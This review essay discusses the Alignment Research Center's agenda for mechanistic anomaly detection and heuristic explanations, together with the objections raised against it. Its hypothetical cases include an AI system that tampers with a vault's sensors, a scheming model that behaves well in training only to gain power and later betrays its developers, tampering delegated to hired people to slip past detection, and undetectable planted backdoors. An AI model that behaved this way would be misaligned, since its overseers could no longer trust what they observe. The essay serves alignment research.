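In his sequence of posts on ARC's agenda, Matolcsi describes a vault guarded by an AI system. No robber in the training data uses nanobots, but after deployment one sends in a swarm that picks up the diamond. The AI system builds its own swarm and shoots the robber's down, so the diamond falls back into place without leaving the vault. The cameras show a diamond because the diamond is there. But the explanation of the training data includes neither nanobots nor the physics they rely on, so it doesn't cover this case. Matolcsi finds it hard to believe that anyone can draw a boundary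 between sensor tampering and this defence.

Christiano's procedure of leaving out rare parts of the explanation cannot distinguish the nanobot defence from an unprecedented kind of tampering. The procedure treats a mechanism as suspicious if it accounts for less than a share ε of the training behaviour, and these two both account for none of it, so changing ε would not help. Cleaner training data would not help either.

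Christiano himself described the problem in the 2022 Alignment Research Center post. If nobody attempted a robbery in training, the absence of thieves explains every appearance of the diamond, and the detector may flag a clever defence just as it would flag tampering. Wu writes that a detector that can't distinguish the two would have a prohibitively high false-positive rate.

Matolcsi's colleagues at ARC agreed that false alarms of this kind would probably happen, but most expected fewer than he did. He suspects that a slightly different type of drill would be enough to cause one, while others thought it would take something more outlandish. He is not sure the disagreement is meaningful, because nobody has a detection algorithm whose false alarms one could count. An ARC researcher who replied to *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* also named false alarms as one of the biggest objections.

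Vaniver, commenting on the 2022 post, argued that the work people most want from AI will typically succeed for new reasons. A new cancer drug, for example, cannot cure patients "for the normal reason" if there are no earlier cures to compare it with. Christiano replied that the patient should *appear* healthy on camera for the normal reason, which is that the patient is healthy, but may *become* healthy for a new one. Similarly, any defence of the diamond is acceptable as long as the safe diamond produces the picture. The definition must therefore single out one point in the causal chain leading to the picture. Christiano concedes that this looks impossible with a single sensor.

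The harm done by a false alarm depends on what the detector is for. Developers watching for a treacherous turn could have people examine each flagged input, which Christiano thinks may be acceptable. An owner who uses the detector to choose plans for the vault would discard the nanobot defence and lose the diamond.

### The fragility of sensor tampering

ARC's proposed repair needs at least two sensors, such as a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond. It assumes that half-finished tampering makes the sensors disagree, while half-finished protection does not. Suppose a thief will succeed unless the system both locks the door and lowers a grille. The system could instead tamper with the sensors by hanging a photograph in front of the camera and putting a weight on the plate. The table shows what the sensors report if only some of these actions happen.

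| Actions carried out | Honest plan: (1) lock the door, (2) lower the grille | Tampering plan: (1) hang the photograph, (2) place the weight |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Camera: no diamond. Plate: no diamond | Camera: no diamond. Plate: no diamond |
| Only (1) | Camera: no diamond. Plate: no diamond | Camera: diamond. Plate: no diamond |
| Only (2) | Camera: no diamond. Plate: no diamond | Camera: no diamond. Plate: diamond |
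| Both | Camera: diamond. Plate: diamond | Camera: diamond. Plate: diamond |

The nanobot defence passes this test. Without it, the robber gets away with the diamond and both sensors report the loss.

Matolcsi describes the repair as deleting actions from the plan and running the predictor to see what the sensors would then show. ARC's written versions delete parts of the explanation instead. Wu would search for an explanation π that still accounts for the high reward in training but makes the estimator G predict inconsistent cameras on the new input, and would flag the input only if such a π exists.

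The version in the 2022 Alignment Research Center post uses the correlation between the sensors:

1. Take every sub-explanation that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the training cases in which the camera and the plate both look right.
2. Keep only those that also account for each sensor's reading on the new input, taken separately.
3. Among these, find the one that accounts for the least of the agreement between the two readings. If it accounts for little or none of it, flag the input.

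On a tampered input, a sub-explanation can include the photograph as the cause of the picture and the weight as the cause of the plate's reading, but leave out the single plan that produced both. It then explains each reading but not their agreement, so the detector flags the input. On the nanobot input, a sub-explanation must include the defence, because nothing else explains the separate readings. It must also include the fact that a safe diamond makes both sensors look right, because that is why they agree in training. These two facts explain the agreement, so the input passes.

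Christiano thought this looked plausible for simple explanations such as those used in cumulant propagation, but he set it aside until ARC knew more about how explanations work. Matolcsi calls the idea clever but doubts that it will work, and he points out that nobody has a procedure for it. If the system wrote its plans in English, anyone could delete half the sentences and run the predictor again. He thinks random deletions might expose some tampering even if nobody could read the plans. He also supports experiments that add noise to a model's activations to see whether the noise reveals deception. None of these experiments needs a deductive explanation, and he never saw a concrete proposal for how one would help.

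He also never understood how deleting parts of an explanation would work. An honest defence succeeds partly because gravity is constant, and he has no idea whether the sensors would disagree if that fact were removed from the explanation. They might if one of the sensors were a pressure plate, because without gravity the plate would register nothing while the camera still showed the diamond. The 2022 version seems to rule out this deletion, since an explanation without gravity would also fail to explain why the sensors agree in training. But checking this requires a working definition of an explanation, which ARC does not have.

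The number of possible deletions grows exponentially with the length of the plan, reaching about 10³⁰ for a plan with 100 actions. Matolcsi is less worried about this because he expects an efficient search to be enough, and a simple case supports him. Suppose a plan tampers with two sensors and each takes 20 steps, all of them necessary. Deleting each step on a coin toss would leave the tampering with just one sensor intact only about twice in a million attempts. Deleting a single step would expose the plan on the first attempt, because it would spoil the tampering with one sensor but not the other. A plan with backup steps would be harder to expose.

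A system can also avoid the test by having somebody else do the tampering, for example by hiring people. Carrying out half of the hiring plan probably means that nobody gets hired, and the sensors agree. Deleting parts of the explanation could still work if the explanation includes separate claims that these people will tamper with the camera and that they will tamper with the plate. But it might include only the claim that they are competent and want the vault to look safe. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* calls this a teleological explanation. Matolcsi's example is expecting food in a shop because the staff are competent and it is their job to stock the shelves. He thinks any concise explanation of a world full of agents must include some steps like this, and he never learned how many ARC would allow.

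ARC's *Can we efficiently distinguish different mechanisms?* suggests closely supervising a system's actions for signs of delegation. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi, someone who had recently returned to ARC accepts that people cannot be certain that an AI system built by another AI system is aligned. The writer says ARC can offer the first system good alignment techniques but cannot promise that every later system will be aligned. The reply does not address tampering by hired people.

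According to Matolcsi, the objection that ARC accepts as a weak spot concerns a robber who also tampers with sensors. Suppose the robber wants to take the diamond and hang a photograph in front of the camera, and the system defends the diamond, the camera and the plate. If everything except the defence of the plate is deleted, the robber takes the diamond, the camera shows the photograph, and the plate registers nothing. The sensors disagree, so the detector flags an honest plan. Working with explanations avoids this false alarm if the defence of the diamond is familiar, because the training behaviour depends on that defence and no acceptable sub-explanation can leave it out. The false alarm remains if the defence is as new as the nanobots.

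### The usual reason of a scheming model

Matolcsi's other main objection concerns a model that, like Christiano's paperclip model, behaves well in training only because that serves its own goal. Suppose the goal is power. The model later acts against its developers because that has become the better way to gain power. If the usual reason is defined as "whatever helps the model gain power", it has not changed. A narrower definition might separate the two cases, but it could bring back the false alarms. Matolcsi does not rule out a definition that avoids both problems, but he never understood why ARC believes one must exist.

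Christiano had answered a similar objection from Vikrant Varma in the comments on the 2022 Alignment Research Center post. Suppose the model considers on every input whether to tell the truth or turn against its developers, and in training it always decides to tell the truth. A sub-explanation can replace that decision with the constant "tell the truth" and still explain the training behaviour. On a new input where the model decides to lie, this sub-explanation doesn't explain the answer, so the detector flags it. The explanation based on power still covers both cases, but the detector needs only one good explanation of the training data that fails on the new input.

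This is a good answer if the decision is a distinct step in the computation and almost always comes out the same way in training. Matolcsi notes that the model may already have committed small acts of subversion during training. Suppose it did so on one input in 10,000 and ε is 0.001. Treating the decision as fixed still accounts for 99.99% of the training cases, so the detector works. If it did so on one input in 100, the fixed decision accounts for only 99%, and every acceptable explanation must include the possibility of betrayal.

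The reply also shows why the false alarms are hard to remove. A good explanation of the training data can leave out both the decision to lie and the nanobots, so the detector that catches the lie also flags the nanobots. Comparing sensors helps with the nanobots but may not help with betrayal. A model that has no reason to hide a theft can leave the sensors alone, and they will then all correctly show that the diamond is gone.

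### Whether different mechanisms can always be told apart

Ramana Kumar raised a different problem in the comments on the 2022 post. The explanation describes circuits inside the predictor, while people care about a diamond in the world. A group of circuits might imitate object permanence on the training data without tracking whether the object is the same one. The explanation could then still apply to a new input where somebody has taken the diamond.

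Christiano was willing to assume that the predictor's concepts are arbitrarily strange, but he could not see how this failure would happen. He asked what event in the world would make the diamond appear undisturbed, and what circuit would handle both that event and an ordinary diamond by the same mechanism. Kumar also suspected that the approach was unfalsifiable. He argued that if a predictor "knows" that the diamond is gone, ARC's definitions already imply that the usual explanation does not apply. Christiano replied that once researchers can formalise and find explanations, they can test the method on backdoors and small cases of sensor tampering.

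The closest thing to a counterexample comes from number theory. The Fermat test checks whether a whole number *n* is prime by picking a random smaller number *a* and testing whether *a*ⁿ leaves the same remainder as *a* when divided by *n*. Every prime passes for every *a*, but so do rare composite numbers called Carmichael numbers. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17, which passes because 2, 10 and 16 (its prime factors minus 1) all happen to divide 560.

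In ARC's analogy, passing the Fermat test corresponds to sensors that show smiling people, primes to people who are really happy, and Carmichael numbers to sensor tampering. Someone who uses the test to search for a prime with some rare extra property may find a Carmichael number instead. If no efficient calculation could tell the two apart, understanding the test completely would not help. ARC concludes that interpretability and most other approaches to alignment would face the same obstacle with sensor tampering.

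The Rabin–Miller test can distinguish primes from Carmichael numbers. It uses the fact that, when divided by an odd prime p, a square leaves remainder 1 only if the number squared leaves 1 or −1. The numbers 2⁵⁶⁰ and 2²⁸⁰ both leave remainder 1 when divided by 561, but 2¹⁴⁰ leaves 67. Since 67² also leaves 1, 561 cannot be prime.

Christiano knows of no function that clearly has two mechanisms but no efficient method for distinguishing them. He doesn't treat this as strong evidence, because without a definition of "distinct mechanisms" it is hard to say what would count as a counterexample. Mathematicians also had the Fermat test long before they found efficient tests that reject Carmichael numbers, and training might likewise find a good predictor but no way to recognise tampering. In the ARC post, he guessed there was perhaps a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms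 are distinguishable" is true and rules out sensor tampering.

### Safe distillation

Because it is hard to say what counts as an anomaly, ARC often studies an easier problem called safe distillation. Developers have a trusted model *T* that reasons at great length before it answers. They train a smarter model *U* to give the same answers much faster, but they worry that *U* may be scheming. The detector has to flag inputs on which *U*'s answer differs from the one *T* would give. It cannot run *T*, because it has to finish in about the time *U* takes.

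This removes the philosophical difficulty. If both models answer yes or no, an anomaly is an input *x* with *U*(*x*) ≠ *T*(*x*), so false alarms and misses have an exact meaning. Detecting these anomalies also seems possible in principle, because *U* learned to solve the same problems as *T* and may compute the right answer somewhere even when it gives a different one. As Matolcsi understands it, ARC thinks that any solution to mechanistic anomaly detection must at least solve this problem.

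Matolcsi doubts that having *T* makes detection much easier. The vague plan was to find parts of *U* that play the same role as parts of *T*, and to use them to predict *T*'s answer. In his chess counterexample, *T* is the minimax algorithm, which follows every line of play to the end of the game and assumes that both sides always choose their best move. *U* is a strong neural network. They often choose the same move, but *T* takes exponential time. With 30 legal moves in each position, looking just ten moves ahead means following about 590 trillion lines of play. Matolcsi cannot imagine matching *U*'s activations to parts of that calculation, so he does not see how the match could reveal that *U* is deliberately playing badly.

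Realistic cases look almost as hard to him. *U* might answer in a single pass through the network while *T* writes out a long chain of thought. If the models can also search the web or consult people, an explanation of why they agree has to include facts about the web and people. He concludes that developers would still have to detect anomalies from examples, even with a trusted model that defines the right answer.

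A 2026 exchange in the comments on *Returning to ARC* suggests a way around the chess problem. Christiano says that a good explanation of a chess program should let an estimator calculate how likely the program is to win from a given position. In a game where the program is not trying, the estimate should be lower, because trying is one of the mechanisms that make it win. The estimator doesn't need to represent the idea of "trying", and nobody has to match the network to minimax. But the estimator also needs an explanation of the opponent, and Christiano expects that explaining a chess network would be about as hard as explaining a language model.

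This approach replaces "the usual reason" with an outcome that people can define, such as winning. Christiano would treat attempts to seize power the same way, by using the estimator to estimate the probability that an investigation of an incident would find something horribly wrong. That probability should rise sharply when the model makes its attempt. It may not if the model could also deceive the investigators, which is the sensor tampering problem again. Christiano accepts that someone would then have to do the "philosophical work" of referring to the causes of observations, such as the diamond behind the picture. He says his account of this is far from complete.

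### ARC's assessment in 2026

The main plan of the Alignment Research Center (ARC) no longer depends on mechanistic anomaly detection. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, its 2026 overview, describes a plan to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. Detection is the last of the plan's five ingredients and the only optional one. It lacks a well-defined conjecture, and the overview points out that nobody has provided serious evidence for the hope behind it. Many others at ARC remain optimistic, but for now they are mostly working on explaining why models achieve a low loss.

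According to the overview, detection would, if it worked, solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by means its developers did not intend. It might also help define precisely what the model should be trained to achieve. Such a definition has to distinguish a world that looks good because it is good from one that looks good because somebody has hacked the cameras. ARC has therefore postponed the question of what makes a reason "usual", and may face it again in its main plan.

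*MAD Agenda*, a post from outside ARC, aims to propose concrete mathematical conjectures whose proof or refutation would count as progress on mechanistic anomaly detection. Its writer plans to look for collaborators once the problems are better defined.

Christiano wrote in the comments on the 2022 Alignment Research Center (ARC) post that if the approach failed, it would most likely be because nobody could define what an explanation is or find explanations for a model's important behaviours. By 2026 he thought the bottleneck was probably finding explanations. In a footnote to *Returning to ARC*, he says this is why ARC has recently spent little time on how to define a training goal in terms of the causes behind observations.

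## Whether explanations of trained networks can be found

ARC's detector needs an explanation of why a trained network behaves as it does. Such an explanation may not exist or may take too long to find. ARC is confident that explanations exist and much less sure that anyone can find them.

### The no-coincidence principle

ARC's confidence rests on the no-coincidence principle, an informal rule proposed by the mathematician Timothy Gowers. Under this principle, if something in mathematics looks like an outrageous coincidence, there is a reason for it. For example, nobody has proved that all ten digits appear equally often in π. Mathematicians believe they do, because it would be an outrageous coincidence if 3 made up 11% of the digits, and nobody sees any reason why it would.

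The reason can be a heuristic argument rather than a proof. Odd primes leave a remainder of 1 or 3 when divided by 4. Wu notes that as one counts up through the first 10,000 primes, those with remainder 1 outnumber those with remainder 3 only once, which has about a 1% chance of happening in a random walk. Mathematicians have a heuristic explanation for this, but the only proofs assume strong forms of the Riemann hypothesis, which is unproved.

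The principle does not imply that there is a reason for every true statement. For example, the first 100,000 digits of π contain more odd digits than even ones, and there is probably no way to show this without a long calculation. But random digits would also include more odd ones about half the time, so this needs no explanation.

How unlikely a fact must be before it needs an explanation depends on how many similar facts one could have picked. For example, ten bits can specify any one of 1,024 statements. If each statement has a 1% chance of being true, about ten will be true by chance. A coincidence is outrageous only if chance would be expected to produce fewer than one such case among all the candidates.

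Wu applies this standard to neural networks. A network of a given size has a limited number of possible weight settings. Suppose one random function is drawn for each setting. If even the best of these functions would almost certainly have a higher loss than the trained network, then the network's low loss is an outrageous coincidence, and by the no-coincidence principle it has an explanation.

### A version for circuits

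An informal principle is hard to test, so in February 2025 the Alignment Research Center's *A computational no-coincidence principle* proposed a precise conjecture about reversible circuits. These circuits map strings of 3*n* bits to strings of 3*n* bits, and no two inputs give the same output. A circuit has property *P* if no input ending in *n* zeros produces an output ending in *n* zeros.

A circuit that shuffles strings at random is extremely unlikely to have property *P*. There are 2²ⁿ inputs that end in *n* zeros, and each has a 2⁻ⁿ chance of producing an output that also ends in *n* zeros. The probability that none of them does is about e^(−2ⁿ), or roughly 1 in 10^455,000 for *n* = 20. ARC suggests building random circuits from *n*² layers of *n* gates. For *n* = 20 there are fewer than 10^70,000 such circuits, so not even one of them should have *P* by chance.

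Some circuits have *P* anyway. A circuit that flips every bit turns *n* zeros into *n* ones, so it has *P* for an obvious reason. The conjecture is that every circuit with *P* has some structure of this kind, and that a short text can point it out. Formally, it says that there is a checking program *V* whose running time grows only polynomially with the size of the circuit. *V* receives a circuit and an advice string π, and it must meet two conditions:

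- For every circuit with *P*, there is a π of polynomial length that makes *V* accept.
- For 99% of random circuits, no π makes *V* accept.

The advice string serves as the explanation. It may not be a proof, because *V* may accept some circuits that lack *P*. For example, a circuit might leave the first *n* bits unchanged and shuffle the other 2*n* at random. Only 2ⁿ different inputs to the shuffled part end in *n* zeros, so the chance that the circuit has *P* is about 37%. *V* must accept the circuits of this type that have *P*, and if no other structure distinguishes them, it will also accept those that lack *P*.

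The remaining 1% is essential because if *V* had to reject every circuit without *P*, the conjecture would be equivalent to NP = coNP. Roughly speaking, NP = coNP would mean that whenever no input to a circuit does a certain thing, there is a short proof that none does. Most complexity theorists think NP = coNP is false, and so does ARC. Under the weaker condition, *V* only has to detect that a circuit is unusual in a way that might give it *P*. For example, *V* could accept every circuit with a strange mix of gates, because very few random circuits have one.

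ARC chose this property after rejecting simpler ones. It first considered circuits that output 1 on every input, but *V* could check for that by trying a few random inputs, without any explanation. Sampling does not help with *P* when *n* is large. If *n* is 100, for example, a typical random circuit violates *P* on only about one in 10³⁰ of the relevant inputs. ARC also proved a version about counting triangles in graphs, but found the setting too simple to be interesting.

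### What would settle the conjecture

The conjecture may never be proved. The Alignment Research Center post says that, if true, it is probably independent of the standard axioms of set theory, because nobody could rule out that some circuit has *P* by chance. Somebody might still find a particular *V* that seems to work. It would check heuristic arguments as a proof checker checks proofs, which would be a step towards the estimator G. But the conjecture doesn't require π to describe the circuit's structure, so it could be true for the disappointing reason that some clever form of sampling meets both conditions.

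A refutation could lead ARC to give up its belief that neural networks are explainable and change its research direction, but it would be hard to obtain. To exhibit a counterexample, someone would need an infinite family of circuits and a proof that they all have *P*. As a reader points out in the comments on *A computational no-coincidence principle*, that proof could serve as the advice string. A refutation would therefore have to show that counterexamples exist without producing any.

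According to an ARC researcher in the same discussion, many theoretical computer scientists think the conjecture is false. One critic argues that most mathematical truths have no explanation shorter than checking them, and that mathematicians get a different impression because they choose to study questions with attractive structure. ARC replies that the principle covers only facts too unlikely to be due to chance. ARC's researchers have also examined small circuits with *P* and found that the structure responsible was obvious, but they acknowledge that small circuits are weak evidence about large ones.

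The case from mathematics that most worries Matolcsi is the Hadamard conjecture. It says that for every multiple of 4 there is a square grid with that many rows, filled with +1 and −1, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expect this to be true, but he and his colleagues at ARC could not find a simple argument for it. ARC is therefore more or less committed to believing either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the explanation. Matolcsi calls this an awkward belief to build an alignment plan on.

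Two later works extend the circuit conjecture without proving or refuting it. *Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) shows that, given an extra assumption, a slightly weakened form of the conjecture implies much stronger ones. *Wide Neural Networks as a Baseline for the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* (2025) proposes a version for neural networks. It finds, by an approximate calculation, that very wide networks with random weights behave like random functions if the activation function is nonlinear and averages 0 on standard Gaussian inputs. ReLU averages 0.399 on these inputs, so one would have to subtract that amount first. The networks may also need to be exponentially wide before their outputs are independent enough. The paper leaves open whether its version of the conjecture is true.

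### From existence to discovery

Even if the conjecture is true, it implies only that a suitable π exists. An explanation could be easy to check but hard to find, like the solution to a Sudoku puzzle. In *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, ARC admitted that there was no simple intuitive story for why the search should be feasible. The Alignment Research Center post still expresses hope. It argues that finding explanations becomes a well-posed search problem once somebody defines them, and that if the search is infeasible, interpretability in general faces an important obstacle.

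Ideally, every coincidence would have an explanation that a computer could find quickly, but Wu thinks this is far too optimistic. ARC could manage with less, because every network it wants to explain comes from a feasible training run. It would be enough if coincidences that are feasible to find also had explanations that are feasible to find. For instance, if training takes *T* steps, finding an explanation might also take about *T* steps. Wu considers even this unlikely because of a technique from cryptography.

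### Obfuscated weights

Obfuscating a program means rewriting it so that it does the same thing but nobody can follow how. The relevant kind is indistinguishability obfuscation, which Canetti et al. (2025) describe as altering programs just enough that nobody can tell apart the altered versions of two programs with the same length and behaviour. For example, *x*² + 2*x* and (*x* + 1)² − 1 always give the same number but reach it by different steps. If both were written as programs of equal length and obfuscated, no fast procedure could determine which obfuscated program came from which formula.

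Most cryptographers believe that any program of reasonable size can be obfuscated in this way. Such obfuscation would directly obstruct mechanistic anomaly detection because it hides the steps by which a program reaches its output. Suppose two networks of the same size predict the same footage in every situation, but only one does so by tracking the diamond. After obfuscation, no efficient analysis of the weights could tell which network was which.

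Wu applies the idea to the circuits in ARC's conjecture. It is easy to build a circuit with *P* by adding a special rule for inputs that end in *n* zeros. The rule would leave a trace in the wiring, which *V* might be able to detect. Obfuscating the circuit would erase the trace unless it also appeared in the circuit's outputs. The obfuscated circuit is still easy to produce, so if explanations were always as easy to find as coincidences, *V* would have to recognise it without any advice. Wu does not rule this out but thinks it is a lot to require. He also cites work showing that, in some settings, an attacker can plant a cryptographically undetectable backdoor in a classifier.

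Ordinary networks may be much easier to analyse than these examples suggest, because gradient descent, the usual training procedure, is not designed to obfuscate them. But ARC wants a method that works even in the worst case.

### Recording structure as training creates it

ARC's answer is to watch the network being trained. To plant an undetectable backdoor, an attacker has to generate a secret key and use it to alter the weights. This alteration can't be detected in the finished network, but a complete record of the computation that produced the weights includes it.

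Wu describes how an explanation, π, could be developed as the network trains. Before training, the weights are random, so there is nothing to explain and π is empty. Each training step changes the weights a little, and a second procedure would change π a little at the same time to account for any structure that step added. Wu hopes that gradient descent, because it follows only local improvements, cannot insert a whole backdoor in a single step.

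Wu combines this with a lower standard for the explanation. The explanation must cover everything the model relies on to achieve its goals, but it may ignore structure that arose by accident. Suppose one part of a network outputs 1 on a small and hard-to-calculate share of inputs, and training never adjusted that part because it made no difference to performance. The model probably has no strategy that depends on the exact share, so a rough guess is good enough. Wu admits that the standard is informal, and says that any hope of using heuristic arguments against worst-case failures depends on meeting it.

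Wu expects π to be about as big as the model. According to the 2026 reply to Matolcsi by someone who had returned to ARC, ARC hopes for a single π with roughly a trillion parameters for a network of that size. This π should be enough to answer typical questions about the network, but someone who asks a very specific question, one that takes *n* bits to pick out, may have to supply another *n* bits of advice.

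In its 2026 overview, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) suggests what such a record might contain, using the example of AlphaZero, a game-playing network that learned without a training set. A short program containing the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determines all of the network's weights. This program is a complete description, but running it means repeating the whole training. ARC therefore suggests adding a series of programs, each longer and faster than the last. It admits that many of its ideas about structure are half-baked and that it doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this type. It would consider continued failure on simple examples "a huge red flag".

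Recording also requires access to training from the start. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* describes a scenario in which ARC brings a finished method to an AI company that is still building on a base model from years before. Matolcsi believes ARC would accept that its plan could fail in this case, unless the company agreed to train a new model from scratch. In the experiments by Keenan and colleagues, the defender cannot use the approach because they receive a trained network and do not know how it was made.

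### Facts that the network learned from the world

Matolcsi's biggest fear about ARC's plan concerns facts that have no explanation inside the network. For example, the language model GPT-2 follows "Barack" with "Obama", but the full reason lies in American history, which nobody could reconstruct from the weights. *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* calls such facts empirical regularities. An explanation of the network would have to assume them, much as a proof assumes axioms.

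It is hard to decide which regularities an explanation can treat as given. If it can treat any regularity this way, it can include "the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to". That would fit the training data perfectly, but it would hide the motive of a model that behaves well only to gain power. ARC would want the explanation to break this regularity down into its causes, but not the "Barack Obama" regularity.

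Explaining too much is also a problem. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity causes both. A search that rewards deeper explanations might use up its compute rediscovering Newton's theory before it reaches anything related to deception. When Matolcsi was at ARC, the plan was to design a score that would direct the search towards the parts that mattered, but he saw no way to build one.

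One reply in the comments is that training already solves a similar problem. Gradient descent finds a workable balance between memorising facts and deriving them from something more general, without anyone specifying which facts to memorise, and a search for explanations might do so too. Matolcsi was not persuaded, because gradient descent only has to produce a network that performs well. The search would also have to expose scheming, even where doing so made the explanation no simpler and no better at predicting performance.

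A reader of ARC's post on the circuit conjecture raised a related concern, that an explanation of a language model's low loss could consist mostly of stored facts and contain little about the reasoning that might be dangerous. The reader argued that a model needs a vast amount of knowledge to predict text, and that most text requires little reasoning.

ARC had been willing to take some logical facts as given, such as the value of a queen in chess, but it changed its position after Matolcsi left. In its 2026 reply, ARC says it now wants to explain everything that happens in a purely computational system. For example, if losing its queen makes a chess program much less likely to beat a certain opponent, an estimator should be able to calculate by how much, more accurately than one could by playing many games. The estimator may rely on observation only for facts about where the inputs come from.

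ARC also no longer plans to choose which details to include in the explanation π. The estimator now has a computing budget, and π covers only the structure that training has put into the network. The estimator handles the many unstructured details by computing for longer.

The overview gives a reason for treating the data and the model differently. How often people ask a chatbot for help with homework has to be measured, because it can't be calculated. Measuring it is reasonably safe because nothing has shaped the world's statistics to look good to the developers, whereas training has shaped the model's weights to look good to them and possibly to deceive them. The argument does not cover all the data that a deployed model receives, because attackers or other AI systems may design some inputs to mislead.

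Combining samples with knowledge of the model and the form of its input distribution can give a more accurate estimate of the average output than sampling alone. Suppose the inputs *x* follow a Gaussian with standard deviation 1 and an unknown mean, which is really 0, and the model computes ReLU(*x* − 3). Its output is above 0 on only about one input in 740. With a large number *T* of samples, averaging the outputs gives a mean squared error of about 0.0002/*T*. If we instead use the samples only to estimate the mean of *x*, and then calculate the average output with the formula for a Gaussian after a ReLU, the error is about 0.0000018/*T*, which is 110 times smaller.

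This advantage depends on the inputs being Gaussian. If values above 3 are more common than in a Gaussian distribution, the calculated average will be too low however many samples one takes. Rare failures depend on the parts of the distribution where samples provide the least information.

ARC also needs a way to avoid mistaking a fact about the model for a fact about the data, and it proposes preferring simple facts. A few parameters are enough to record that "Obama" follows "Barack", whereas recording that a particular model always behaves well would take a description about as complicated as the model. No sensible learning method would choose a hypothesis as complicated as the claim that the world produces only inputs on which this model behaves well, although one could make that claim in theory.

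That answer is weaker for a model whose success depends partly on outside tools or other people. ARC would learn facts such as "the calculator gives correct results" from data, and would aim to learn roughly as much as the model has learned. According to the reply, someone still has to decide which of these facts to include. According to the overview, ARC has spent very little time thinking concretely about real data, but now regards it as a series of well-defined technical questions.

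### The odds

In *Returning to ARC*, which announced his return as executive director in 2026, Christiano divides ARC's plan into two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding these explanations for neural networks is feasible, and he puts the chance of that at "less than 50-50".

His case for the search rests on the history of mathematics and physics. Researchers have found thousands of surprising patterns by hand and eventually explained nearly all of them by hand too. Gradient descent now finds far more complicated patterns, so it might also find their explanations if people knew how to set up the search. The critic's point about attractive questions also counts against this argument, because mathematicians can drop a problem that makes no sense to them, while ARC has to explain whatever training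 produces. Christiano gives the example of GPT-5.6, which solves simple generated maths problems at a high rate that nobody can calculate from its weights.

He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its work obsolete. Those goals include finding explanations automatically and efficiently, doing so for models trained on real-world data, and using the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. According to Matolcsi, people at ARC usually gave its ambitious plans a 10–20% chance. Matolcsi put it at about 0%, judging the plan as it stood when he left in January 2025. The 2026 reply described changes made since then, and he answered that he was no longer close enough to the work to discuss them.

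Christiano says that if ARC fails, there is a significant chance it will find out within 6 to 12 months, by the summer of 2027. ARC's decision to explain everything in purely computational systems makes failure easier to recognise, because if it cannot explain a network trained on a fully specified task, it can no longer attribute the failure to an empirical regularity.

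## Where deductive estimates have been tested, and what that says about detection

Explaining large trained networks may be infeasible, but simpler deductive estimators already run on small ones, and researchers have compared several of them with sampling. Wu's March 2025 thesis lists as an open question whether any of these techniques could beat baselines at empirical mechanistic anomaly detection. No published attempt to answer it was known as of October 2026, though one may exist.

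The closest evidence comes from experiments that used deductive estimators for tasks other than anomaly detection, such as estimating the probability of a rare output, improving a network's accuracy or predicting its average output. These tasks all concern a whole distribution of inputs, whereas a detector has to assess one input at a time.

### Rare outputs of language models

Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model does something too rare to show up in random tests. For a model *M*, an input distribution *D*, and a program *C* that outputs 1 when the model's output is catastrophic, the goal is to estimate the probability that *C*(*M*(*x*)) = 1 when *x* is drawn from *D*.

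Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* connects this problem to the vault. A robber or AI system skilled at tampering with sensors might still get caught once in a trillion attempts. If developers could estimate the probability of detectable tampering and train the system to lower it, they might get a system that defends its sensors, even without training examples of sophisticated tampering. The estimate could be rough, because a model that sometimes decides to cause harm should do so far more often than a harmless model would by accident.

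Wu and Jacob Hilton, a researcher at ARC, studied a much simpler version with three small language models of one, two and four layers. The rare event was that one particular token (a word or part of a word) would be the model's top prediction for the next token. They defined eight prompt distributions, each of which draws every token independently at random. For instance, one produces strings of hexadecimal digits and another produces English words at their usual frequencies. They developed their methods on four of the distributions and kept the other four for the final test.

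To estimate the true probabilities, the researchers ran each model on about 4.3 billion prompts from each distribution. They then chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. The methods being tested could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually miss any given target token. The estimates of the true probabilities are rough for the rarest tokens, since a one-in-a-billion token turns up only about four times in 4.3 billion prompts.

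The methods inspired by deductive estimation are called activation extrapolation. They record activations on random prompts, fit a distribution to them, and calculate the probability of the rare output from that distribution. The more successful one, Quadratic Logit Decomposition, uses the last vector of activations before the model scores the possible tokens. It splits this vector into a part along one chosen direction and a remainder, and treats the two as independent. This lets it pair any first part with any remainder, which turns 65,536 runs into about 4.3 billion artificial samples.

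Suppose the target token wins only when both parts take unusual values, and each does so on one prompt in 10,000. Each unusual value will occur six or seven times in 65,536 prompts, but probably never both on the same prompt. About 43 of the 4.3 billion combinations will contain both, which gives an estimate of one in 100 million. This estimate is correct if the parts are independent.

A simpler method, Gaussian Logit Difference, measures the gap between the target token's score and the highest score of any other token. It treats this gap as Gaussian and estimates how often it is positive.

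The competing methods use importance sampling. They search for prompts that make the target token more likely, sample those prompts more often, and give each one a lower weight to correct for the oversampling. One version adjusts each prompt token separately. The other changes a prompt one token at a time and can find tokens that matter only in combination.

Wu and Hilton scored an estimate *q* of a true probability *p* with the Itakura–Saito loss:

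loss = *p*/*q* − ln(*p*/*q*) − 1

The loss is 0 for a perfect estimate and depends only on the ratio of the two probabilities, so a given relative error counts the same however rare the token is. An estimate ten times too low has a loss of 6.7, and one ten times too high has a loss of 1.4.

Both importance sampling methods beat Quadratic Logit Decomposition, which beat Gaussian Logit Difference. Gaussian Logit Difference did barely better than using the best single constant as the estimate for every token, which is roughly what plain sampling amounts to here. Before scoring, the researchers rescaled each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of the other target tokens. The results therefore show how well each method ranks the tokens more than how accurate its raw estimates are. Someone facing an unknown risk could not rescale estimates this way, because they would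 have no true probabilities to fit the formula to.

Activation extrapolation's advantage over plain sampling is also weak evidence for deduction, because the method deduces only the last step and measures the activations by running the model. Wu and Hilton tried estimators based on covariance propagation, but these performed poorly. The real activations were far from Gaussian, especially when the prompts contained only a few different tokens.

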